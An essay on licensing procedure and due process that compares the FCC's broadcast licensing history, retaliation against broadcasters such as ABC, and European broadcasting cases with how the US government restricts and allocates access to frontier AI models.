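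The FCC counted ownership of other newspapers or stations against an applicant, especially if they were in the same town. It strongly favoured applicants whose owners would work full-time at the station. It considered a past record as a broadcaster only if it was unusually good or bad, and gave little weight to experience, because it didn't want to discourage newcomers. It would usually ignore programme plans, since rivals tended to submit similar ones and comparing them took time. Two commissioners dissented because they wanted to keep more flexibility.

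The FCC published its criteria to make decisions more consistent and hearings shorter, though it admitted that "difficult cases will remain difficult". Applicants then knew what to claim. According to Blake, they arranged their companies to score well until they all looked alike, and officials had to search for trivial differences. One applicant gained an advantage by promising more restrooms than its rival. A contested case went through an administrative judge, a review board, the commissioners and then a court, and often lasted more than a decade.

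The statement didn't cover stations seeking to renew their licences. When the FCC used its criteria anyway in 1969 to prefer a challenger over a Boston broadcaster, the industry was alarmed, and the next year the FCC adopted a policy that practically guaranteed renewal for any station without serious faults. A court struck that policy down in 1971, but Kahn notes that the FCC kept favouring existing stations case by case. Renewal also gave politicians a way to threaten stations that criticised them. Because the FCC favoured existing stations, newcomers had to meet criteria that existing licensees mostly didn't have to meet. Trusted partners could easily gain a similar advantage over newcomers if the first list becomes the starting point for every later one.

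### Susan Bechtel's application

Susan Bechtel wanted to build an FM radio station in Selbyville, Delaware. Hers would have reached 21% more people than the station proposed by Anchor Broadcasting, which won the permit in 1989. But she was the only one of four applicants who didn't promise that the owners would help to run it. By then the preference for full-time owners had turned into a formula. An owner who held a share *s* of the company and promised to work *h* hours a week earned

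10,000 × *s* × (*h* / 40)²

points, and the FCC added up the points of all the owners who would work there. A lead of 1,250 settled the matter whatever the owners' experience or local roots. Suppose a sole owner who has never worked in radio or visited the town promises 40 hours a week, for 10,000 points. A veteran broadcaster who has lived there all her life promises 37 and gets 8,556. She loses because of three hours a week. Had she promised 38, she would have scored 9,025, close enough for her experience to count.

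The FCC at first refused to consider Bechtel's objections to the preference, and a court sent the case back. The FCC lost again in the D.C. Circuit's *Susan M. Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission* (1993), where Judge Stephen Williams found the preference arbitrary and capricious. The FCC had applied the preference for 28 years without collecting any evidence that it worked. Winners could abandon their promises without penalty and sell the station after a year. One applicant got full credit for a partner who had paid $10 for a 10% stake. Wealthy retirees were promising to move to small Delaware towns they had no connection with.

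The FCC's best argument was that the formula was at least objective. Williams replied that it only looked precise, because officials had no data to justify squaring the hours and mostly took applicants' promises at face value. He was still fairly sympathetic. He wrote that applicants will fake whatever officials reward, but that commissioners who rely on intuition instead create "rich opportunities for graft and corruption". Selbyville is a good example of the faking, and Miami of the corruption.

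Bechtel could challenge the criterion only because the FCC had published it and used it against her, and because a judge could review whether the agency's decisions were reasonable. Many organisations left off the trusted-partner list may have failed an equally pointless test, but they can't find out whether they did.

### Lotteries

In the early 1980s the FCC had to license two mobile-phone networks in each of 734 markets. It awarded the first 30 markets by hearing, which took more than two years. Congress authorised lotteries in 1981 and amended the law in 1982, and the FCC used them to award the remaining 1,408 licences from 1984 to 1989, according to Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (1998).

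Many members of Congress had expected the lottery to break ties between equally good applicants. The FCC instead used it as the main way to choose, and its only serious check was whether the winners met a minimum standard. The licences were free, worth up to tens of millions of dollars, and easy to resell, so nearly 400,000 applications arrived. Firms that Hazlett calls application mills prepared the engineering plans and financial papers for people who had no intention of running a phone network. He estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion, roughly $1,250 to $2,500 per application.

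The lotteries were also slow. Blake reports that disputes over cheating at one point held up a third of the rural licences. Winners often sold their licences to real phone companies as soon as they could, so the licences were in effect auctioned anyway, with the lottery winners keeping the money.

### Auctions

In 1959, the economist Ronald Coase proposed selling licences. Defenders of hearings usually argued that frequencies are scarce, so the government must decide who deserves them. Coase replied that land, labour and nearly everything else of value are scarce too, yet nobody holds hearings to decide who may buy land. He argued that interference between stations required only that the law define who can transmit on which frequency and where. People could then buy and sell those rights, which would tend to go to whoever could make the most of them. Coase credited Leo Herzel, who had suggested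 auctions as a student in 1951.

Congress did not allow licences to be auctioned until 1993, and even then it excluded radio and television stations. Hazlett's explanation is that free licences gave regulators an influence over programmes that the First Amendment didn't let them exercise openly. Congress extended auctions to new commercial stations in 1997.

The FCC held its first auction in July 1994, for ten national paging licences. Bidding ran for 47 rounds over five days and raised $617 million. Companies could bid on all the licences at once and watch the prices, which helped those that needed several licences to build a network.

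| Method | Average time from application to award | Example of demand | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 720 days | 6 applicants for one television channel | None |
| Lottery | 412 days | About 280 applications per mobile-phone licence | None |
| Auction | 233 days | 30 applicants for 99 mobile-phone licences | Over $20 billion in winning bids by April 1996 |

The times come from the FCC's report to Congress, as summarised in RCR Wireless News' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. They aren't a fair test of the methods, since the FCC used them for different kinds of licence and wanted Congress to renew its power to hold auctions. Some cases also ran for a decade, far longer than the 720-day average.

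Bazelon and colleagues found no reliable estimate of what the FCC spent on choosing licensees before 1994. Kwerel and Felker (1985), two FCC staff members, estimated that in a hypothetical mobile-phone market an auction would cost about a sixth as much as a hearing or a lottery, saving around half a million dollars. That implies a cost per market of about $600,000 for a hearing or lottery and $100,000 for an auction, including costs to the government, to applicants, and to customers from delay.

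Applicants also exploited the auction rules. The FCC reserved one group of mobile-phone licences for small businesses and businesses owned by women or minorities, and let them pay over ten years. But large companies could supply up to 85% of a bidder's capital, and NextWave, the biggest winner, had backing from Qualcomm and Sony. Cheap credit encouraged reckless bids. One winner defaulted immediately on $874 million, and another went bankrupt owing more than $1 billion.

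Totals for auction revenue need the same care. Kwerel and Strack (2001), in the FCC staff paper *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, put the revenue from 32 auctions at over $32 billion. A few years later the Government Accountability Office put the total for 59 auctions at $14.5 billion, according to RCR Wireless News' *GAO*. The first figure probably includes large bids that the winners never paid.

### Scarcity and danger

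A second station on 1230 kilohertz would have drowned out the first, but two hospitals can use the same frontier model without harming each other, at least while there is enough computing capacity for both. Officials restrict the model because someone might use it to do harm.

Officials guarding a dangerous model therefore have to decide only whether each applicant is safe enough, whereas the FCC had to choose the best of several and might turn down perfectly good ones. The answer for one hospital doesn't depend on how good the others are, so officials don't need to hear rivals together, rank them on 13 factors or search for minor differences between them. A test with a pass mark takes much less work than a contest, and officials can run it before anyone releases the model.

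Mistakes in licensing broadcasters also differ from mistakes in controlling access to AI models. When the FCC gave a frequency to the wrong applicant, it also wrongly refused the right one. The damage was usually modest, and a better owner could buy the station later. When officials give a hostile user access to a model that can break into computer systems, they may not be able to undo the harm, but they can avoid ever making that mistake by refusing nearly everyone. An FCC that refused everyone would have had to explain why there were no broadcasts, whereas officials who refuse too many hospitals have little to explain, because hardly anyone will connect a later break-in with a model the hospital never had. Wrongly refused applicants therefore probably need more protection when the government restricts access because of danger than when it does so because of scarcity.

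Lotteries are a poor way to allocate access to something dangerous because they treat everyone in the draw as equally acceptable. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply for 100 places and ten of them are fronts for hostile intelligence services. A random draw has about a 65% chance of admitting at least one of the ten. If officials first screen the applicants and catch nine of the ten, the chance falls to about 10%, and the draw contributes nothing to that reduction. A free draw for something valuable also attracts speculators, as the FCC found, and each extra application leaves officials less time to screen the rest.

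Auctions have a different problem, because bids for AI models may not reflect their value to the public. A phone company can afford a high bid for a frequency because it expects customers to pay for the service, so its bid partly reflects what the service is worth to them. A criminal group's bid for a hacking tool would reflect how much it expects to steal. The rural hospitals and community banks that President Trump named in his June order would often lose to richer organisations that need the model less. Auctions also work partly because owners can correct early mistakes by reselling what they bought, whereas a restricted model is only safe if its users can't pass it on.

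The government could screen organisations first and then auction access among those that pass. That would be safer than an auction alone, and Kwerel and Strack similarly assume that any method must prevent interference before money is considered. But once officials have declared 500 organisations safe, only a real shortage, not danger, would justify admitting just the 100 highest bidders.

Limited computing capacity can create that shortage. Suppose a developer can serve 200 organisations in the first weeks and 500 have passed the security test. Choosing among them resembles the FCC's task, so the older methods become reasonable again. The developer could charge more, as companies normally do, or draw lots among the 500, which is the tie-breaker that Congress had in mind for the phone licences. The *Ashbacker* rule matters here too. If officials approve the first 200 organisations to apply,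 the 201st is in Ashbacker's position and has to displace one that is already approved. A published closing date would prevent this, and the Supreme Court remarked that the FCC apparently didn't have one. Refused organisations also need to know the reason, because a bank refused as unsafe has to improve its security, while one refused for lack of capacity can wait.

### Private contacts, evidence and cost

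The lesson from Miami applies whatever the reason for limiting access, because trusted-partner status is valuable and a small number of people influence who gets it. The 1976 ban on private contacts almost certainly doesn't apply, since officials hold no formal hearings on who gets in. Officials also need to talk informally with companies about threats and software flaws. But they could still log every conversation about whether to admit a particular organisation, including calls from members of Congress and from the developer, and show that organisation the log. This would take very little effort, and officials could withhold entries that would reveal an intelligence source.

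In *Bechtel*, the court accepted that agencies must sometimes act on predictions, but expected them to check later whether the predictions had come true. Frontier models change within months, so officials choosing early users can't wait for years of evidence before they set criteria, but they could test the criteria afterwards. If they admit some organisations because they hold a particular security certificate, they could check after each restricted release whether those users had fewer stolen accounts than users admitted on other grounds. The numbers would be small at first, and officials might have to rely on a plausible criterion for a year or two before they could test it. They shouldn't leave it untested for 28 years, as the FCC did.

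Whether published criteria just teach applicants to fake them, as *Bechtel* also seems to suggest, depends on the criterion. A retiree's promise to move to Selbyville was worthless unless he moved, and the FCC hardly ever checked. But if officials require a second login step for remote access, and test it, a hospital that installs one only to qualify still becomes harder to break into. Officials should want applicants to do that. They should be more wary of criteria that an applicant can meet on paper, such as a written security policy or a majority of respectable shareholders, because NextWave showed how easily a company can arrange its ownership to suit the rules.

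The FCC's experience is strong evidence against giving every applicant a full hearing. Hearings averaged 720 days, 60 times as long as the GPT-5.6 preview, and even an auction would take most of a year. Much of that time was spent comparing applicants with each other, which officials would not need to do if they used a pass mark. BIS classifies exports one product at a time, in 14 days, which is a more realistic model for officials who have to decide on applications from a few hundred hospitals and banks between one launch and the next.

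## Licences used against critics: broadcasting in the United States and Armenia

The Washington Post Company later acquired the Miami television channel that the FCC gave to L.B. Wilson in 1960. In early 1973, while the *Washington Post* was reporting on the Watergate burglary, a group with ties to President Richard Nixon's friends asked the FCC to take the channel away from the company. Officials who can refuse to renew a licence have some influence over whatever else the licence holder does, including what it publishes.

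### Watergate and the Florida stations

The company owned stations in Miami and Jacksonville, and both licences were due for renewal in early 1973. At the time, any rival could apply for a station's licence when it came up for renewal. Around the New Year, three groups applied for the Jacksonville licence and one for the Miami licence. One of the Jacksonville applicants had raised money in Florida for Nixon's re-election. The Miami group included law partners of George Smathers, a former senator and a friend of Nixon.

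Months earlier, on 15 September 1972, Nixon had told his aides H.R. Haldeman and John Dean that the *Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems", and pointed out that its owner had to renew a television licence. Dean replied that outsiders were filing more challenges to licence holders. The public learned of the conversation in 1974, during the impeachment inquiry.

The tape proves that Nixon wanted to use the licences against the newspaper, but the evidence that the White House organised the challenges is circumstantial. The challengers denied it, and they had a commercial motive, since a Miami television licence was very valuable. Investors with links to Nixon's circle had already applied for the licence there in 1970, two years before the burglary. But supporters who knew what Nixon wanted wouldn't have needed instructions to file a challenge.

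In December 1972 Clay Whitehead, who ran Nixon's telecommunications office, also proposed a bill that would lengthen broadcasters' licences from three years to five and protect stations from challengers. In return, stations would have to answer at renewal for bias in the network news they carried. Congress did not pass the bill.

Both Florida stations kept their licences, but the contest took more than two years. Katharine Graham, who ran the company, wrote in her memoir *Personal History* (1997) that it cost over a million dollars in legal fees and that the share price fell by more than half, although the whole stock market was falling in 1973. In 1996 Congress ended such contests by forbidding the FCC to consider rival applicants at renewal. The FCC must now renew a licence if the station has served the public interest and has no serious violations or pattern of abuse. A President who wants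 to threaten a station therefore has to work through the FCC.

### The FCC and ABC

In January 2025 Trump made Brendan Carr chairman of the FCC. Carr's Democratic predecessor had just dismissed three complaints about election coverage by ABC, CBS and NBC stations, along with a petition against the licence of a Fox station. Within days the FCC revived the three complaints but not the Fox petition. In July it approved the sale of CBS's parent company, Paramount, about three weeks after Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over a CBS interview. Carr said the approval and the settlement were unrelated.

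That September, ABC suspended the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel for several days. In comments to the FCC, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted that Carr had called Kimmel's monologue about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk a "concerted effort to lie to the American people". Carr had also said the companies could do this "the easy way or the hard way".

On 27 April 2026 Trump told ABC to fire Kimmel over a joke about him and the first lady. The next day the FCC issued a two-page order requiring the eight stations that ABC owns to apply for licence renewal by 28 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026). In its later lawsuit, ABC (2026) calculated that the order brought the renewals forward by 2.5 years (Durham) to 5.2 years (Philadelphia). The FCC had not required early renewal from a major broadcaster for 50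 years, according to Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026), and the industry's trade association complained that the order was "creating uncertainty for all broadcasters".

Carr (2026) defended the order in letters to two Democratic senators on 3 June. He said it came from an investigation into whether Disney, ABC's owner, had discriminated by race or sex in the name of diversity. The timeline supports his account, since he asked for the investigation in March 2025, 13 months before the joke. The FCC demanded documents that June and more in February 2026, and told Disney that its answers were "deficient, nonresponsive, and disingenuous". Carr had also said publicly in March that early renewals were possible. He denied singling out ABC, pointing out that the FCC had called in the licences of another broadcaster, Bridge News, the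 day before.

But a long investigation doesn't explain why the FCC acted on that particular day or chose such a severe measure. Carr's examples of penalties for not answering FCC inquiries properly are fines, the largest a proposed $300,000. He also told the senators that the FCC was "reserving judgment", although he had told reporters two days after the order that Disney "created racially segregated spaces", according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC’s Carr Says ABC License Review Tied to Discrimination* (2026). In July he said that the review would take into account ABC's decision not to broadcast a speech by Trump, which has nothing to do with hiring, as Rowe (2026) reported in *Carr says ABC decision to not broadcast Trump speech will factor*.

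Carr also accused Democrats of doing the same thing. He wrote that after Democratic senators complained about the news on Sinclair's stations, the FCC under President Joe Biden approved few or none of the hundreds of Sinclair licences that came up for renewal. If that is right, officials can put pressure on a company by leaving its application undecided. The company then has no refusal to appeal. Exporters whose applications stall at BIS are in the same position.

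ABC sued on 18 August. Government lawyers argued that Congress lets only the appeals courts review FCC orders, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. Carr argued that the FCC had decided nothing yet and that Disney was fighting "at the wrong time in the wrong court" (quoted in Hearn (2026), *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*). This argument is serious because a licensee has plenty of protection before it loses anything. The usual steps are public comments, a hearing before an administrative law judge that can take months or years, and then an appeal, according to an FCC document. ABC's lawyer answered that the FCC was making the company wait with its "head on a guillotine", according to CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*.

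On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan, a Biden appointee in Washington, agreed with ABC and halted the review until the case ends. To show retaliation, a speaker must prove that officials acted in a way that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that they did so because of the speech. AliKhan found that the review alone met the first requirement because it put the licences at risk. On the second, she wrote that it was "no coincidence" that the order came a day after Trump's post, and that Carr "has taken President Trump’s rhetoric as his marching orders" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*).

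The judge also refused to dismiss the lawsuit, but she would not bar the FCC from "any actions, formal or informal" meant to influence ABC's programmes, because ABC hadn't said what future threats it expected (Kunzelman and Bedayn (2026), in *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). The ruling is preliminary, and the FCC disputes it on the facts and the law.

ABC already had published rules, notice, stated reasons and a right of appeal. These protections did little against the pressure because they mostly help a licensee at the end of the process, and going through the process was itself the punishment. ABC won this round because a judge was willing to consider the motive before the FCC had finished, and because Trump had stated his wishes in public. If he had telephoned Carr instead, ABC would have had much less evidence to show the judge.

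### Refusals without reasons in Armenia and Bulgaria

Meltex, an independent Armenian company, ran the television channel A1+ in Yerevan. A law passed in 2000 required broadcasters to compete for licences before a commission appointed by the president. In April 2002 the commission gave A1+'s frequency to another company, and the channel went off the air. Meltex bid for other frequencies through 2003 and lost every time. The commission held hearings and announced the winners, but never explained to Meltex why it had lost.

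In *Meltex Ltd and Movsesyan v. Armenia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that Armenia had violated Meltex's freedom of expression. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows states to license broadcasters, but refusing a licence still interferes with expression, so the refusal must be "prescribed by law". The court has long held that such a law must protect people against arbitrary decisions. Armenian law listed criteria for choosing between bidders, but it gave Meltex no real protection because the licensing commission gave no reasons for its refusal, and nobody could tell whether it had applied the criteria.

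Meltex had to show only that the commission hadn't explained its refusals. The judges did not need to find that it was punishing A1+ for its journalism, as the channel's supporters believed. ABC, by contrast, had to prove why officials acted, which is usually the hardest thing to prove about them. It also didn't matter that Meltex had never held the licences it was refused, which might have defeated an American due process claim after *Roth*.

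A second case shows why courts need to review a regulator's reasons. In 2000 a Bulgarian company, Glas Nadezhda, applied to run a Christian radio station in Sofia. The broadcasting regulator refused, saying that the proposal failed to meet some of its criteria or met them only in part, but it did not explain how. It had discussed the application in private, and it didn't hand over the minutes even after a court ordered it to. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court then declined to examine the regulator's assessment, which it considered a matter of discretion.

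In *Glas Nadezhda EOOD and Elenkov v. Bulgaria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights found two violations. The Bulgarian regulator had said only that the company's application failed the criteria, which did not protect the company from arbitrary treatment. The national court then refused to examine the substance of the decision, so it was not an effective remedy. The regulator's reason is very close to "did not meet security requirements", and the company's inability to get the substance reviewed resembles the position of a foreign company that asks to be removed from the Entity List.

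The rulings didn't get A1+ back on its own frequency. Armenia changed its law to require reasons and paid Meltex €20,000 in damages, but it also suspended new competitions for about two years because of the switch to digital television. When the commission held one in 2010, A1+ lost again. An official who has to give reasons can still choose the winner first and write the reasons afterwards, but the applicant then has specific reasons to challenge.

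### American rules for licences that touch speech

In 1962 Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to Maryland's censorship board. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film, but prosecuted him anyway for skipping the procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the procedure was unlawful. If the board refused a film, the exhibitor had to start a lawsuit, and neither the board nor the judges had to act quickly. Justice William Brennan reasoned that a censor's business is to censor, so he may care less about free expression than a court would. Brennan set three conditions for such schemes:

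- the censor must prove that the film is not protected speech;
- within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it;
- the court must decide promptly.

The Court has since relaxed these conditions for officials who are not judging content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case on permits for large gatherings in parks, it did not require the city to go to court or bear the burden of proof there. The city still needed adequate standards, and courts had to be able to review its decisions effectively.

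When a licence affects speech, a lack of standards counts against the government, whereas under *Roth* it leaves an applicant without a claim. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court let a newspaper challenge a rule that gave the mayor almost unlimited discretion over permits for newspaper racks on city pavements. The newspaper did not have to apply for a permit first, because publishers who depend on a mayor's goodwill may censor themselves.

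Officials can also suppress speech through informal requests, without using a licence. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading. It sent a book distributor lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked him in advance for his cooperation, and reminded him that it recommended prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what he had done about them. The distributor stopped selling the books. The commission argued that it only gave advice and had no power to punish anyone. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court called this a system of informal censorship, with none of the protections of a criminal trial. It also let the publishers sue, although the commission had written only to the distributor.

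The modern version of the rule comes from *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, then New York's insurance regulator, met executives of the insurer Lloyd's in 2018. According to the National Rifle Association, she told them that they had broken insurance law in several ways, and that she would be less interested in pursuing this if they stopped doing business with gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to stop. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could sue. Officials may criticise a group, urge others to avoid it and punish real violations, but they may not threaten companies with enforcement in order to punish or suppress the group's advocacy.

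The NRA has gained little from the ruling. In 2025 a lower court held that Vullo was personally immune from paying damages, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

### Testing a "voluntary" request to limit a model

Under *Vullo*, a court asks whether a person could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges have used four factors as a guide, and the table applies them to the June 2026 request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6.

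| Factor | Vullo and Lloyd's | Officials and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Allegedly offered leniency in exchange for dropping gun groups | Not public |
| Power over the company | Could investigate and fine insurers | Commerce had just shut down a rival's models with an export order |
| How the company took it | Agreed and cut its ties | Announced "Bad news" and complied |
| Mention of consequences | Allegedly raised violations of insurance law | Not public |

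The second and third factors point towards coercion. But under *Vullo*, a coercive request is unconstitutional only if the official is trying to punish or suppress speech. If officials wanted to keep hacking tools from criminals, *Vullo* wouldn't apply unless releasing a model counts as speech. OpenAI could still complain that the government was threatening to use powers it did not have, but that would be a statutory claim.

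A developer would have a much stronger claim if it could show that officials restricted its model because of what its executives had said. Anthropic won on that ground against the Pentagon in California, using officials' emails and memo as evidence. No similar evidence has become public about GPT-5.6.

A plaintiff would also have to prove that the request caused the limit. That would be easy for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI said it did, but hard for Gemini 4 Carbon, because Google may have chosen the early users for its own reasons. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), whose posts social-media companies had removed, lost for a similar reason. The companies had been removing such posts before officials pressed them, and the plaintiffs couldn't connect particular removals to particular officials.

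The most likely plaintiff is a customer, because a developer that has agreed to a request has reasons to stay on good terms with the officials who made it. *Bantam Books* helps a customer's case, because the publishers there sued over letters sent to someone else, but they were defending their own books. A bank that wants GPT-5.6 to check its payment software is closer to a reader who could not get the books, and in *Murthy* the Court was reluctant to let people sue merely because they wanted to hear what someone else might say.

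### Are models or their answers speech?

No appeals court has decided whether the First Amendment covers the release of an AI model. The nearest cases are about software. In the 1990s the US government required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get an export licence before he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A trial judge held in 1996 that its source code was speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed and held that the export rules failed the *Freedman* test because officials had almost unlimited discretion, cases referred to the President had no deadline, and courts could not review a refusal. The last two are still true of export licences. But the appeals court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the opinion is not binding.

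Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but probably doesn't protect weights, which instruct a machine and which nobody discusses number by number. It probably protects a model's answers when a person uses them to say something, much as it protects a company's spending on political advertisements. They doubt that a model has speech rights of its own.

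A developer could object that this division breaks down for a language model, because its function is to produce language and its training reflects editorial choices about what it should say. Courts have been cautious so far. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

Even if a model is speech, the government may restrict what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function. A threshold for hacking ability also looks like a rule about function, but a rule that kept a model from users because of its political answers would not.

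If models are not speech, a licensing scheme only has to satisfy the ordinary law described earlier, and an applicant may be owed very little. Even if they are speech, the government would not necessarily have to let everyone use them. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a government approval requirement enacted by Congress, partly because its procedures would protect developers. But the trusted-partner arrangement has no published standards, no deadline for deciding applications and no route to a court, so it would probably fail even the relaxed test for park permits. The 30-day limit on the government's examination is the only part that resembles *Freedman*'s short fixed period, and it doesn't cover decisions about applicants.

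The ban on retaliation applies whether or not access to an AI model counts as speech. Officials may not refuse a newspaper a liquor licence because of its editorials, even though selling liquor isn't speech. A newspaper that officials kept off the trusted-partner list because of its reporting would have the same claim. It would first have to find out that they had refused it, and then prove that its reporting was the reason.

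## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases differ a great deal in how easily an applicant can find out that officials refused it, and why. The table compares them on the four safeguards, on speed, and on whether anyone outside the agency could review the result.

| Case | Published criteria | Notice | Reasons | Appeal | Time to decision | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
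| June 2026 order on Anthropic's models | None | Phone call, four hours before | Legal provisions, few facts | Arguably, to the signer's subordinate | About a day | None |
| Trusted-partner list | None | None required | None required | None announced | No known deadline | None so far |
| Ordinary export licences | Yes | 20 days to reply | Yes, security permitting | To the head of BIS | 90 days, with pauses | Very narrow |
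| Entity List | Yes, but loose | None before listing | A sentence or two | Request to the same committee | 30 days to vote on removal | Very narrow |
| Blacklists in court (Ralls, Xiaomi, Anthropic) | Broad tests in statute | Little or none | Few before a lawsuit | To a court | Days to months | Yes |
| Radio and television licences | Yes, from 1965 | Yes | Yes, in writing | Inside the FCC, then a court | 720 days on average, by hearing | Yes |
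| Licences used against critics (ABC, Meltex) | Yes | Yes | ABC yes, Meltex no | ABC: after a full hearing | ABC: undecided after seven months | Yes |

### Reasons and the courts

Agencies seem to give fuller reasons when a court will read them. The Pentagon strengthened its case against Hesai once its own lawyers expected to lose, and officials began explaining No Fly List decisions to Americans after a judge ordered a new procedure. By contrast, the committee that runs the Entity List faces little scrutiny from courts, and it doesn't have to explain why it refuses to remove a company.

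Ordinary export licences don't fit this pattern. Courts can review a licence refusal no more easily than an Entity List decision, yet BIS has to send the exporter a fairly detailed explanation. BIS probably benefits from explaining its refusals, since it wants American exporters to come back with a safer sale. It also already has the reasons, because any department that objects has to justify its objection to the others. BIS has much less interest in helping a foreign company that the committee considers a danger.

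Anthropic's blacklisting doesn't fit the pattern neatly in another way. Officials knew that a court could review it, and an under secretary wrote a four-page memo, but Anthropic saw the reasoning only after it sued. The prospect of a lawsuit leads officials to record their reasons, but the affected company will get them in time to correct a mistake only if a rule requires officials to send them. BIS's licensing staff had such a rule, and Armenia's broadcasting commission did not.

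### Secret evidence and public tests

Officials who rely on secret evidence can usually publish the test they apply to it. BIS does this for the Entity List, and Congress did it for the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The White House order on frontier models requires secrecy for the benchmark and for the models developers give the government, but not for how officials help choose partners.

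The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details and threat data could become targets. That is a good reason to restrict access to test results and intelligence files, but not to the criteria for choosing partners.

Nvidia's H20 chip is the best counterexample, because Nvidia designed it to stay just within the limit that BIS had published. A developer could likewise keep a model just under a published hacking threshold, and a front company could keep its foreign ownership just under a published limit.

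Tax collectors have long dealt with this problem by publishing the tax rules but keeping secret the formula that picks returns for audit. Officials could similarly publish what they require of a trusted partner and keep private what makes them suspicious, such as an odd pattern of logins. But the two can't always be separated. If officials require that an organisation be free of "significant" foreign influence, they must either publish a percentage that a hostile firm can stay just below, or leave honest firms unsure whether they qualify.

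Published criteria aren't always sensible, as the FCC's 28-year preference for full-time owners showed. But applicants also exploited the earlier system, in which officials could justify almost any choice. In Miami they lobbied the commissioners instead of rearranging their companies to fit published criteria. Secrecy mostly shifts the advantage from people who can hire a lawyer to read the rules to the few who are old friends of an official.

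### Newcomers and people with something to lose

Courts give more protection to people who lose something they already have than to people who never had it. The government owed Ralls an explanation because the company owned its wind farms, but Professor Roth had no promise of another year of employment, so the university did not have to give him reasons or a hearing.

Outside the courtroom, whether a party already has something to lose or is only applying for it is a poor guide to how much procedure it gets. Anthropic had two models on the market and Esquel had a working mill, yet both got less procedure than a company asking BIS for permission to sell servers to Malaysia for the first time. Ashbacker was only applying for a new frequency, but the broadcasting statute gave it a right to a hearing. Nobody has a vested right to export, but exporters have a timetable because President Clinton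 set one in 1995.

What people get seems to depend more on whether someone wrote a procedure before the decision came up. Export licensing has had decades to develop forms, deadlines and a named contact, while the trusted-partner arrangement was a few weeks old when officials first had to choose.

Clinton set a timetable for exporters' applications without a court ruling or a new statute. Trump could likewise give organisations that want early access to a model a deadline for a decision and a written answer. They might not be able to enforce these commitments in court, but exporters can't ordinarily enforce Clinton's timetable either. With a timetable, applicants still know whom to chase and when an answer is late. This is much weaker than a right, and thousands of export applications stalled in 2025 despite Clinton's timetable.

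### Getting out by negotiation

Companies tend to negotiate an end to a restriction when no independent body can lift it, as ZTE, Sandvine and (over the export order) Anthropic did. Xiaomi, which could take its case to a judge, made no commitments.

But Ralls won in court and still negotiated, because the ruling gave it a fairer procedure, not the right to keep its projects. The settlement spared its other American wind farms. Esquel had no such ruling to bargain with and was still listed a year after the committee voted to remove its mill conditionally. So independent review doesn't end the bargaining, though it probably gets the company better terms.

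Negotiation is also quicker than litigation. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, while Xiaomi needed about four months of litigation. Anthropic began challenging the Pentagon's label in March and was still waiting for the D.C. Circuit in late November. Many companies would sensibly negotiate, but a rural hospital left off the trusted-partner list has nothing to offer the government in return.

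The table does not show that safeguards make decisions slow. The FCC's hearings had the most procedure and took longest, and the export order had very little and took about a day. But BIS classifies products in 14 days under published criteria, while the trusted-partner arrangement has none of the safeguards and gives outsiders no date for a decision.

### What is new about access to a model

A developer can cut off every user of a model within minutes. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* notes that Claude's landing page showed the model as unavailable within hours of the government's letter. Officials have usually allowed more time for physical goods, such as the 30 days BIS gave in October 2024 to shipments already on their way to newly listed companies.

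Some users who lost Fable may not have known they were using it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in a note to clients titled *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned companies to check whether their internal tools, sales platforms or coding software were sending requests to the models automatically. Some software switches to the newest model as soon as it appears. Notice therefore matters more to these users than to a buyer waiting for a machine, and is harder to deliver.

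The same speed weakens one of the main arguments for refusing people on weak suspicion. Nobody can recall a machine tool from a hostile army, but a developer can end a suspicious customer's access at once and examine what the customer did. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days, partly for this purpose. Wrongly admitting someone to a closed model is therefore less harmful than wrongly approving a shipment, although the developer cannot take back attack code that a user has already copied.

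None of this works for open models, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House framework explicitly exempts them from any restrictions after release.

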